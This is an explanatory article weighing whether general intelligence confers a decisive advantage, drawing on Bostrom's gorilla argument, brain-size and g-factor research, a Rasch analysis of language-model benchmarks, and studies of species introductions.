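# Does general intelligence confer a decisive advantage over specialized capabilities?

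## What the question means and how it can be tested

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including unfamiliar ones. Specialized capability is high performance on a narrow set of tasks. It can come from evolution (a spider's web), training (a program that only plays Go) or design (a pocket calculator). Humans have many specialized capabilities, but they stand out from other animals in how much they can learn that their ancestors never did. Biologists have long asked how much this flexibility benefits an animal. The same question now applies to machines, since AI developers build both narrow systems and systems that can attempt almost any task.

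The question matters because of an argument about human dominance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom attributes that dominance to capabilities of the brain that other animals lack. In the words of the Oxford Martin School's summary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and if machines came to exceed people in general intelligence, the fate of people would depend on the machines in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell named this the gorilla problem. Butterick, in *Domination*, quotes Russell's version as an example of people projecting the past onto the future. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, calls the comparison "pretty compelling" but goes on to question it.

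The comparison between humans and gorillas is compelling, but it does not isolate the effect of general learning ability. Humans also differ from gorillas in other ways, and nobody can rerun history without those differences.

The rival view holds that power comes from specialized skills, numbers, resources and accumulated knowledge, and that cleverness alone would give a newcomer little of it. The history of human brain size gives this view some support. PsyPost's *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* describes work by Jeffrey Stibel, who points to fossil evidence that human brain size levelled off or even shrank over the past 100,000 years. Human capabilities kept growing over that period, which suggests that culture accounted for a good share of the gains.

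### Three separate claims

Arguments about general intelligence tend to conflate three claims. An island might have a large flock of finches that crack one kind of seed very well, and a few crows that eat whatever they can work out how to reach.

- **The average claim:** taking good years with bad, flexibility leaves the crows better off than a specialist's skill would.
- **The novelty claim:** flexibility pays most when conditions change in a way the species has never met, say when a blight kills the seed plant.
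- **The contest claim:** when crows and finches want the same thing the crows get it, even though the finches outnumber them and have lived on the island longer.

The novelty claim can hold while the average claim fails. A crow has to feed its bigger brain every year, so if the blight comes only once a century, the finches may do better nearly all the time. Both claims can also hold without the contest claim, because surviving the blight doesn't involve beating any finches. The argument about gorillas and machines depends on the contest claim, while most of the evidence from animals concerns the average and novelty claims.

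### What makes an advantage decisive

A decisive advantage is one large enough to win a contest even against rivals with more resources, numbers or experience. For example, a chess player who keeps winning after giving up a queen at the start has a decisive advantage, which is much larger than the advantage needed to win six games in ten with equal pieces.

Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is the strongest form of the idea. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives its definition as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short wiki entry on the term, adds that this depends on the agent's situation, since a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So whether a given level of intelligence is decisive depends on who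 else is around and what they have.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote a dissent for Grace's guide, thinks the bar for a decisive advantage is very high. New technologies usually spread because they are more useful when widely deployed, so their inventors sell or lease them. A small group with a lead will also do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its lead is large enough to make up for its size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a team with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold jump. One commenter replied that a group could dominate the world without out-producing it, by controlling the major armies. That seems right as a point about the definition, though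 Christiano answered that an economically dominant firm is more likely to have its assets seized than to seize anyone else's.

Grace also points out that the copies of an AI program might together be far more capable than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners control different copies and the copies don't act as a unit. The gorilla comparison tends to hide this point. Humans didn't act as a unit against gorillas either. A great many people cleared forest and hunted for their own reasons, without a plan. The human case is therefore evidence that one kind of creature can end up in control of another kind's fate, but much weaker evidence that a single agent can take over from its peers.

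A decisive advantage doesn't by itself show a difference in general intelligence. Commenters on Grace's guide argued over how a few hundred Spaniards under Cortés, and again under Pizarro, brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, which had millions of people. Some credited superior technology. Others pointed to the diseases the Spanish carried by accident and the many local rebels who joined them. None of these explanations requires the Spanish to have been more intelligent than the people they conquered.

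### Comparing brains across species

Theories of large brains are hard to test on people because the genus *Homo* has only one living species, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Which came first*. Birds, by contrast, come in many species with a wide range of brain sizes. Biologists therefore use brain size as a stand-in for general ability and look for patterns across hundreds or thousands of species. However, *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* says that whether brain size predicts cognitive ability at all "remains highly controversial".

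Raw brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* points out that a cow's brain is well over 100 times larger than a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Bigger bodies need more brain tissue because they have more muscle fibers to control and more skin to monitor. But across species, brain size increases more slowly than body size. By the traditional estimate, brain mass in mammals rises with roughly the ¾ power of body mass, so a muskrat with 16 times a mouse's body mass has a brain about 8 times as big.

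What biologists want is *relative* brain size: how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body. They plot the logarithm of brain mass against the logarithm of body mass, fit a line through all the species, and record how far each one falls above or below it:

log(brain) = a + b × log(body) + residual

Here *b* is the exponent, and the residual is the relative brain size. In *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) estimated *b* at about 0.59 for birds. They measured brain volume in 4,744 museum specimens of 1,217 species by filling the skulls with lead shot and then measuring the shot.

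In an invented example, the line predicts a 2-gram brain for a 100-gram bird. With that exponent, it predicts a brain of about 4.5 grams for a 400-gram bird, because 4 to the power 0.59 is about 2.27. The small bird's brain actually weighs 3 grams and the large bird's weighs 4. The small bird's residual, in natural logarithms, is log(3/2), or about +0.41, meaning its brain is 50% larger than expected. The large bird's is log(4/4.53), or about −0.12. The large bird therefore has a smaller *relative* brain size, even though its brain is heavier. The encephalization quotient, common in popular writing, expresses the same comparison as a plain ratio. Scientific American gives 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins and 0.5 for oxen.

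All of this depends on the line, which is disputed. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that the slope differs between groups of animals, so no mammal has a single "expected" brain size. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that the relationship across 1,504 mammal species curves even on logarithmic scales. Brain size rises about 44% less per unit of body mass among the largest mammals than among the smallest. A straight line therefore overestimates the expected brain size of very large mammals, which makes their actual brains look too small for their bodies. A single curve fitted the data much better than a separate straight line for each mammalian order, which suggests that many of the differing slopes came from fitting straight lines to a curved relationship. They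 conclude that earlier findings on relative brain size need to be re-examined. They left open whether birds show the same curve, so for now this concern applies mainly to older studies of mammals.

### Relatives, and the counting of new tricks

Species are not independent data points. Suppose an ancestral crow species evolved a large brain and, for unrelated reasons, was also good at colonizing new places. Its dozens of descendant species would inherit both traits, and an analysis that treated them as independent would count a single coincidence as dozens of confirmations that large brains help species colonize.

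Phylogenetic control is the statistical correction for this. The usual method, phylogenetic generalized least squares, uses a family tree of the species to account for close relatives deviating from the fitted line in similar ways. Pagel's λ sets how strong that similarity is in the model, from 0 (ancestry makes no difference) to 1 (species resemble each other as much as they would if the trait had drifted at random down the tree). In the bird models of Sayol and colleagues, λ was 0.90 to 0.92, so shared ancestry matters a great deal and an uncorrected analysis would greatly overstate the certainty of its results. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* names two limits of the correction: the results are still correlations, which can't establish cause, and researchers have to infer past environments from present ones.

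Testing a claim about flexibility requires a measure of behavior as well as brain size. Researchers usually use innovation rate, the number of new feeding behaviors reported for a species, corrected for how much people study it. For birds, these reports come from short notes on unusual behavior that journals have published for decades. *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* (Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues, 2009) uses a database of 2,182 such reports on 803 species, from 64 journals. A report qualifies if it contains wording such as "novel" or "first description". The entries include a house sparrow that set off an automatic sensor to open a bus station door, a Galápagos mockingbird that pecked food from a sea lion's mouth, and herring gulls that killed small rabbits by dropping them on rocks or drowning them.

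Popular birds collect more reports, and the number of scientific papers on a bird family accounted for 75% of the variation in its number of reports. To correct for this, Overington and colleagues ran a second regression, of reports on papers, and kept the residual, as with brain size and body size. Families with larger relative brain size had a wider variety of innovations, and variety predicted brain size better than the raw total did. New techniques predicted brain size much better than new foods did. This is some evidence that the measure picks up more than a willingness to eat anything, though we can't tell from a note in a bird journal what mental processes produced the behavior.

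### The cognitive buffer hypothesis

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because flexible behavior protects animals from environmental change. *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds* sets out the steps. A large brain helps an animal learn or invent a response to a new difficulty, such as switching foods when the usual one runs short. Fewer animals then die in hard times, and lifespans lengthen. In direct support of the mortality step, Sol, Székely and colleagues found lower adult mortality in bird species with larger relative brain size, as reported in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*.

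To test the link to the environment, Sayol and colleagues used 15 years of satellite data on plant growth and snow to score how much conditions vary across each species' range. Among birds that stay in one place all year, species in more variable places had larger brains relative to body size. Environmental variation explained only 4% of the variation in brain size. Among owls it explained 44%, but that figure comes from just 21 species.

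The exception in their data is the order that includes grouse and ptarmigan. These birds survive harsh winters without large brains, possibly because they have a slower metabolism and eat poor food that never runs out, such as conifer needles. They survive through a narrow adaptation where other birds rely on flexibility, which is some evidence for the rival view.

Researchers also disagree about whether large brains evolved before or after birds moved into seasonal regions. The evolutionary reconstructions by Sayol and colleagues are consistent with brains growing after the move, though they couldn't rule out the reverse order. A study by Trevor Fristoe, Andrew Iwaniuk and Carlos Botero supports something closer to the reverse. According to Birding Wire, it found that large brains helped birds survive in variable habitats but had often evolved in stable ones. This counts against the hypothesis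 as an explanation of why large brains evolved, but it matters less for how useful general intelligence is. If anything, a brain that evolved for some other purpose and then helped in an unfamiliar place is a better example of generality.

### Why introductions, niches and extinctions

The cleanest test of the novelty claim would be to release many species in unfamiliar places and see which ones survive. People have done roughly this for centuries with birds and mammals, and in many cases they recorded how many animals they released and whether the population established itself. Niche breadth, the range of habitats, foods or conditions that a species can use, bears more on the average claim, since it reflects how a species copes with its usual environment. Extinction risk mixes evidence on the two claims, because species face both old threats, such as predators, and new ones, such as mechanized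 logging.

All three measure survival, which falls far short of domination. An introduced parakeet passes the test if its descendants still live in the city park a few decades later, even if they have displaced no native birds. A species can also use twenty habitats without controlling any of them. Survival also means different things for individuals and species, and a trait associated with long individual lives can be associated with poor prospects for the species. Parrot species with larger relative brain size tend to live longer, but *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* notes that longer-lived species are also more likely to be threatened.

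## Is there a general ability to compare?

Asking whether general intelligence beats specialized skill assumes that abilities are correlated. If how quickly a crow learned new foods didn't predict how quickly it learned new routes, predators or tools, "general intelligence" would be a name for a list of separate skills, and the crow's advantage over the finches would depend on how many of those skills it had. Psychologists have studied for more than a century whether human abilities are correlated, and biologists and AI researchers have borrowed their methods.

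### The g factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Later researchers found the same with almost every mental test they tried. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads and at repeating strings of digits. To summarize the pattern, psychologists fit a simple model to the scores:

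score on test i = λᵢ × g + sᵢ

Here *g* is a person's standing on a factor that all the tests share. The loading λᵢ is how strongly test *i* depends on that factor, and sᵢ covers everything particular to the test, including luck. On standardized scores, the model predicts that the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for shapes and 0.5 for digits, the correlations should be 0.56 between vocabulary and shapes, 0.40 between vocabulary and digits, and 0.35 between shapes and digits. In practice, researchers start with the correlations and look for the loadings that come closest to reproducing them. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that *g* accounts for, which here would be 64% for vocabulary and 25% for digits.

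So g is a summary of a table of correlations. It's tempting to think of it as a thing in the head, like the power of an engine, but very different mechanisms can produce the same table. Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed this in 1916. Imagine that the mind consists of thousands of small, independent elements (Thomson came to call them bonds), and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Any two tests will share some bonds by chance. If test *i* uses a fraction pᵢ of the bonds and test *j* a fraction pⱼ, the expected correlation between them is

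√pᵢ × √pⱼ

which has the same form as a product of loadings. A vocabulary test that used 64% of the bonds and a shape test that used 49% would correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, just as before, with no single ability behind the result. The correlations alone can't tell you which model is right.

Whether a general ability exists matters less for predicting who will do well than for explaining how a species or a machine could become better at everything at once. If abilities rise and fall together, a creature that is strong in several will probably be strong in another, whatever the reason. But in Spearman's account a single improvement would raise every ability, while in Thomson's that would take many small improvements.

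The g factor can also show only so much about any one mind, because it describes differences among test-takers. If every crow in a flock were equally clever, their scores would differ only by luck and no factor would appear, though each crow could still learn almost anything. Similarly, a strong g factor among humans doesn't show that humans are more general than gorillas, which would require comparing the two species.

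### Evidence from other animals

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2016), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the search for g in other animals and found recent studies consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They cite reports of a general factor in mice, dogs and cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. But they warn that a statistical factor needs further validation before anyone interprets it as general intelligence, particularly in primates.

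A timid mouse will do badly in a maze, with a strange object, and at almost anything else that involves leaving its corner, so differences in timidity alone could make all the scores correlate. To address this, Grossman and colleagues, in an experiment the review cites, gave mice drugs that change how they react to stress, and managed to separate general learning ability from the tendency to explore. Few primate studies can do anything like that. The primate evidence is also mixed. Federica Amici and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed individual test results from seven primate species and concluded that the primate mind is at least partly modular, meaning that it has separate abilities for separate kinds of problem.

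Burkart and colleagues arrive at a mixed picture of the mind, in which specialized skills, or modules, arise in two ways. *Primary* modules develop more or less automatically and have fixed content. *Secondary* modules become automatic through learning and practice, and their content can vary. Reading is an example, since people didn't evolve to read, but a fluent reader can't help reading a road sign. Secondary modules make generalists and specialists harder to distinguish, because a general learner that has lived for a while will also have many specialized skills. It differs from a specialist in that it could have acquired different ones. Burkart and colleagues also found support for the view that social input during development is critical to building these skills, so an animal's test scores partly reflect its upbringing.

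The evidence from comparing species looks somewhat clearer. The same review cites two meta-analyses led by the anthropologist Robert Deaner. In the first (2006), Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson pooled published experiments on nonhuman primates and found that some groups of species did better across many kinds of test, with the great apes ahead of the rest. *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, a 2014 paper by Fernandes and colleagues, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Two of the review's three authors also worked on Deaner's meta-analyses, so these sources aren't fully independent. Still, an ape that does better than a lemur on one laboratory task will probably do better on another.

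### What brain size measures

Deaner's second meta-analysis (2007) compared measures of the brain and found that overall brain size best predicted these differences. The encephalization quotient, which corrects for body size, did worse. This is awkward because biologists who compare hundreds of species mostly use relative brain size.

A much larger experiment had a similar result. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulsive response in order to reach a goal. In one test, the cylinder task, the animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to go around to the end again instead of reaching straight for the food it can now see. Human infants of 6 to 11 months find a similar task very hard. In the other test, the animal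 learns to find food in one place, then sees the experimenter hide it somewhere else and has to resist going back to the first place. Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size again predicted performance better than relative size. One explanation is that bigger brains contain more neurons, which leaves room for new functional areas.

It is unclear how much this shows about general intelligence. Both tasks measure self-restraint, and according to *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, researchers now tend to treat even that as a family of separate processes. The same review found that common tests of inhibitory control often lack validity and reliability, and that different tests can give inconsistent results. It also cites later studies in which smaller-brained animals performed about as well as larger-brained ones. Members of the crow family, for example, did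 about as well as great apes. Crows pack their neurons more densely than most mammals do, so if performance depends on the number of neurons, brain volume is a misleadingly low measure of a crow's capacity.

MacLean's team also found that primate species with broader diets showed better self-control. This may be evidence that generalists are smarter, or the tests might favor generalists. Kashetsky, Raine and Forrest (2025), in *Cognitive tasks could be biased towards generalists*, encountered this problem when studying wild bees near Ottawa. About a quarter of North American bee species collect pollen from only one genus or family of plants. The others have to learn many kinds of flower, so one might expect them to be better learners.

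To find out, Kashetsky and colleagues put each bee in a small vial and slid in a blue and a yellow strip of paper, one carrying sugar water and the other salt water. After seven rounds of training, they put plain water on both strips and tested which color the bee would try. Fewer bees took part than expected, and specialists were especially reluctant, so they added bees from an earlier study that had used a similar procedure, for a total of 240. Only 123 of these ever drank from a strip. The final test included 51 generalists but only 3 specialists, too few for the planned comparison, so they instead looked at how the bees behaved over the whole series of trials.

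Among the bees that did take part, specialists and generalists didn't detectably differ in learning. This is weak evidence that they learn equally well, since both groups got faster over the trials but neither became more accurate. Specialists also became less likely to take part as the trials went on, compared with generalists. An experimenter who scored every refusal as a failure would have concluded that generalists were smarter. Kashetsky and colleagues suggest testing specialists with the scent of their host plants or with real flowers, though results from different species would then be harder to compare.

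Willingness to try new things distorts measures of learning, but it belongs in any account of why flexible animals survive. A finch that refuses unfamiliar food after a blight will starve, however well it could have learned.

Bees also complicate the use of brain size. Kashetsky and colleagues cite one study in which specialist bees had larger brains for their body size than generalists, and another in which bee species with larger absolute brain size learned better, while the result for relative size was less conclusive. Absolute size seems to be the better guide to test performance in studies of primates, of a broad mix of species and of bees. But it can't be the only factor, because cows would then be far cleverer than mice. It probably works best among animals with similar bodies and similarly built brains.

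The best support for using relative brain size as a proxy for general ability is still its link with innovation in birds, which is based on behavior in the wild rather than test scores. The proxy is usable but noisy, and the noise weakens its correlation with survival. Suppose relative brain size correlates with general ability at 0.5, and general ability correlates with survival in a new place at 0.4. If brain size has no other connection to survival, the two will correlate at only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A weak correlation between brain size and survival is therefore compatible with a fairly strong effect of intelligence. But this calculation depends heavily on there being no other connection. Birds with large relative brain size also tend to live longer, and if a long life helps a newcomer survive for some other reason, the correlation will overstate what intelligence contributes.

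### One score for language models

AI models are in some ways better subjects than animals, because they don't get hungry or hide, and researchers can give every model the same hundreds of questions. Several groups have found that one score, or a small number of scores, captures most of how language models differ across benchmarks. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly as part of a study of routers, programs that send each user's question to one of several language models. A router should send chemistry questions to the model that is good at chemistry if models have specialties, but otherwise it has little reason to consider a question's subject.

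They gave 26 models a set of 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, covering coding, mathematics, office work, tool use and more. To the results they fitted the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised for human tests. It gives each model one number for capability, θ, and each question one number for difficulty, *d*:

probability of a correct answer = σ(θ − d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

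When a model's capability θ equals a question's difficulty *d*, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 88% if θ is 2 points above *d* and about 12% if it is 2 points below. The formula doesn't include subject matter, so under it the model with the higher θ has the better chance on every question, whether about organic chemistry or spreadsheets. If a model had a real specialty, its results would depart from the formula.

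To look for such departures, Wang and colleagues added a term for specialization:

σ(θ − d + p · f)

Here *p* lists a model's particular strengths, *f* lists the features of a question that call on them, and the dot means multiplying each strength by the matching feature and adding the results. Including eight of these extra dimensions reduced the error only from 0.27 to 0.24, with a margin of about 0.02 on each figure. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what actually happened, so that probability was typically about 76% without the extra dimensions and about 79% with them. This gain is small, especially since Wang and colleagues set up the test to favor specialization by estimating the models' strengths from the evaluation questions themselves.

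The results for the six commercial routers in the study are consistent with this. Most of the routers sent nearly all of a benchmark's questions to a single model, which would make sense if models had specialties. But none of the six did better than picking at random between two well-chosen models at the same cost. That is partly because the routers included poorly chosen models, so the fitted formula is the stronger evidence.

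The single score may mean less than its good fit suggests. Part of the fit comes from question difficulty, since any formula can predict the results on questions that nearly every model gets right. More importantly, all 26 models were language models that their developers trained to be generalists. The formula would fail if the list included a chess engine, because no single θ can describe a program that beats every language model at chess and can't answer anything else. The pattern doesn't always hold among language models either. On an older and more varied set of 13 models, sending questions to models by source worked better than sending them by difficulty.

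Thomson's problem also arises in a new form for language models. They learn from largely similar text, and a developer who spends more on training usually improves many skills at once. The resulting correlation between skills could reflect how much each model has learned rather than how well it learns. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found interrelated abilities across language models in 2024, raised this question in their subtitle: "Indications of artificial general intelligence or achievement?" A student who has crammed every subject can get the same exam results as one who picks up new subjects quickly. Only a test in a subject new to both would distinguish them, and most benchmarks cover subjects that the models have studied.

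### LeCun and Hassabis on whether humans are general

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public over whether even humans have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing. He said people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized, and "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He had expressed the same view in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he explained that Meta preferred the term "advanced machine intelligence" because "human intelligence is actually quite specialized."

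Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both sides. Hassabis granted that any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from, a point that rests on the no free lunch theorem. But he held that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He based this on the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that can carry out any computation given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis wrote that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines.

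LeCun and Hassabis used chess as a test case. LeCun said of humans, "We suck", because we lack the memory to search through many possible lines of play. Hassabis replied that it was remarkable people had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Neither argument quite settles whether there is a general ability to compare. A home computer from 1985 is also an approximate Turing machine, and nobody thinks it has general intelligence. The Turing machine argument assumes "enough time and memory", but what matters in practice is how much time, memory and data a system needs to learn something new. LeCun's chess example shows that people fall far short of the best possible play in one domain, but generality concerns how many domains people can learn. Hassabis's point about invention is more relevant to that. Evolution can't have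 selected our ancestors for aircraft design, so whatever specialized abilities they had turned out to be useful far outside the conditions that produced them.

LeCun is right, though, that people judge generality by the tasks they know and care about, which are mostly tasks that people can do.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use that point to argue against ranking minds on a single scale. They criticize the familiar picture in which AI progresses from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. To place a mind on such a scale, you would have to list all the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts and add up the scores. Any choice of weights would be arbitrary, so one scheme might rate a system at 3.56 and another, about as plausible, might give a very different result.

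They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. By this definition, everything is general to some degree, but nothing is completely so. Humans do well in a narrow range of conditions, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. We also can't sense electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads.

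Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange" intelligence, as opposed to the "familiar" kind that resembles our own. It can be superhuman at one task and worse than a child at another, and within one field it can combine deep insight with errors that few people would make. Image-recognition programs, for instance, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs don't understand what they recognize. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which reliably fool humans without showing that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that tend to go with a high score in people.

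Their case is strongest for comparisons between very different kinds of mind, such as a language model, a person and a bee, where nobody has shown that abilities are strongly correlated. It is weaker among current language models, whose abilities are strongly correlated on current benchmarks, so a single score loses rather little information. They allow for this in principle, since they say a single scale discards a lot of information *to the extent that* the correlations between abilities are weak.

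Some comparisons are not arbitrary, even without a single correct scale. Suppose the crow on the island scores 6 out of 10 on each of ten tasks, while the finch scores 10 for cracking seeds and 1 for each of the other nine. If all the tasks count equally, the crow averages 6 and the finch 1.9. The finch comes out ahead only if seed cracking carries more than 5/9 of the total weight, or about 56%. Most ways of setting the weights therefore favor the crow, and in that sense it is the more general animal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept this kind of comparison when they grant that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

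The weights are also less arbitrary for the birds than for a philosopher, because the island's conditions determine them. When seeds are almost the only food, seed cracking may well deserve 90% of the weight, and the finch is better equipped for the island. A blight on the seed plant would change the weights within a season.

"General" can still be used in a modest sense, to mean breadth in what an animal or a machine can learn to do, including things that neither evolution nor training prepared it for. This breadth doesn't require a single mechanism in the brain or a perfect score on every task. We can confidently rank two parties when one is much broader than the other, as with humans and gorillas or a language model and a chess engine. Ranking a person against a language model is much less certain, because each is far ahead of the other on many tasks, and which would win a contest depends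 on what the contest demands.

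## Large-brained species in new environments

An animal released far from its native range has to find food it has never seen, avoid predators it doesn't recognize and survive unfamiliar weather. If the novelty claim is right and flexible behavior helps most in unfamiliar conditions, large-brained species should succeed at this more often than small-brained ones. Biologists can test this prediction because people have shipped so many animals around the world to hunt, farm or keep as pets.

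### Why introductions make a useful experiment

Introductions are useful mainly because people recorded many of the failures, without which it is hard to tell what helps a species colonize a new place. Birds that reached islands on their own show this difficulty. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing and colleagues, 2018) compared 110 bird species that live only on oceanic islands with 1,821 others. The island birds had larger brains for their body size, even compared with their closest mainland relatives. But a reconstruction of the birds' ancestry found that the lineages that moved to islands hadn't started out with larger brains than those that stayed behind, so the difference isn't evidence that large-brained birds make better colonists. The larger brains seem to have evolved after arrival, partly because conditions on islands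 vary more from year to year and the birds can't easily leave in a bad year. Common island colonists include both small-brained birds, such as pigeons and rails, and large-brained ones, such as crows and parrots.

This is only weak evidence against the idea that colonists need large brains, because nobody counted the flocks that reached an island and died out. The birds also had to cross an ocean first, which depends more on wings and wind than on learning. When people introduce a species, they often know how many animals they released. They also transport the animals, so the only remaining step is *establishment*, the founding of a lasting population.

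Nobody assigned species to destinations at random, though, which could bias the results in several ways. One is that people choose which species to release. For example, *Cervus*, the genus of the red deer, appears more often than any other genus in the records used in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008). If people preferred species that were both hardy and large-brained, success due to hardiness would be wrongly attributed to brain size. Sol and colleagues found that introduced mammals have about the same brain size for their bodies as other mammals do, which makes this less likely. However, some groups of mammals are missing from the records, so the results may not apply to them.

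People also choose where to release animals and how many. Large-brained species would look like good colonists if they happened to go to easy places or in big groups. And since the same species often appears many times, forty releases of one kind of deer aren't forty separate tests of whether brains matter. To deal with these problems, researchers fit a model of roughly this form:

log-odds of success = a + b × relative brain size + c × founder number + … + adjustments for species, family, order and region

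The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The adjustments allow for different typical success rates among species, groups and regions, so a single deer species that happened to succeed unusually often can't by itself make brain size appear to matter.

No model can correct for releases that left no record. A landowner who buys 200 deer leaves some paperwork even if they all die, but a pair of escaped pets that dies in its first winter probably leaves none. The recorded success rates, around 80% in the largest data sets for birds and mammals, are therefore likely to be too high. This need not distort the estimated effect of brain size unless people are more likely to notice the failures of large-brained species than those of small-brained ones, or the reverse.

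### Birds and mammals

The main test in birds is *Big Brains, Enhanced Cognition, and Response of Birds to Novel Environments*, in which Sol, Duncan and colleagues (2005) analyzed 645 introductions of 195 species. Species with larger brains relative to their body size established themselves more often, and successful colonists also showed more feeding innovations.

A large brain might help a bird invent ways to feed itself, or it might merely be correlated with some other useful trait. To separate these possibilities, the same researchers used path analysis, which splits a correlation into routes and estimates the strength of each. In their analysis, brain size affected establishment mainly through innovation, as the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts. But the result comes from only a few bird families, so a handful of groups could account for most of it. Path analysis also assumes the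 direction of each causal link, so it can't show that innovation leads to establishment rather than the other way round.

The mammal study covered 446 introductions of 66 species, and 343 of the introductions (77%) succeeded. Relative brain size predicted which ones succeeded, but absolute brain mass and body mass didn't. The coefficient for relative brain size, the change in log-odds of success for each unit of the variable, was 1.938 (standard error 0.641) after allowing for founder number and habitat generalism (how many kinds of habitat a species uses). Sol and colleagues detected no effect of how many young a species has, its mating system, the size of its native range, or whether it came from the same part of the world it was introduced to. When they left out *Cervus* and every species with only a single introduction, the effect of brain size remained but was only just significant (p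 = 0.045).

They calculated relative brain size separately within each order of mammals, so a deer was compared only with other hoofed animals. This avoids comparing brains with very different structures, but it makes the result weak evidence about whether monkeys would make better colonists than deer. The method also relies on straight-line fits between brain and body size, which Venditti and colleagues have since shown to be poor for the largest mammals. A second way of calculating relative brain size gave similar results.

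Relative brain size predicted establishment well, while absolute brain size predicted it very poorly. This is odd because absolute size was the better predictor in laboratory tests. One likely reason is that absolute brain size across a wide range of mammals mostly reflects body size, which made no difference to establishment. Relative brain size may also track something besides problem-solving that helps a species in a new environment, such as a long lifespan.

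### What a larger brain does to the odds

A coefficient of 1.938 is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. Suppose an introduction has a 77% chance of success, the average for mammals. The odds are 0.77/0.23, or about 3.35, and the log-odds are 1.21. Doubling the animal's brain size without changing its body size would raise its relative brain size by log 2 and the log-odds by 1.938 × log 2.

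The answer depends on which logarithm Sol and colleagues used for brain mass. They write only "log" in the article, which could mean natural logarithms or base 10. With natural logarithms, log 2 is 0.693, so the log-odds rise by 1.34 to 2.55, a success rate of about 93%. In base 10, log 2 is 0.301, so the log-odds rise by 0.58 to 1.79, or about 86%. The same calculation for smaller increases gives these figures:

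| Brain size for the same body | Chance of success, natural logarithms | Chance of success, base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 77% | 77% |
| 20% larger | 83% | 80% |
| 50% larger | 88% | 82% |
| Twice as large | 93% | 86% |

This is only an illustration, since no experiment can double a deer's brain and repeat the release. The coefficient is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 3.2, so the figure for a doubled brain could be anywhere from 80% to 97%.

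The benefit in percentage points also depends on the starting success rate. If the true rate is below 77% because so many failures went unrecorded, a larger brain could raise it by more than the table shows. Doubling brain size would raise a 50% chance of success to 79% with natural logarithms or 64% with base 10, but would raise a 5% chance only to 17% or 9%.

### Reptiles, amphibians and fish

Biologists generally regard frogs and lizards as less flexible in their behavior than birds and mammals, so if large brains help by making behavior flexible, they might help frogs and lizards less. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, studied 561 introductions of 72 amphibian and reptile species. They controlled for the number of separate attempts to introduce a species to an area, rather than the number of animals released. Larger relative brain size was associated with success in six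 of the seven biogeographic realms, the large regions into which biologists divide the land by its plants and animals.

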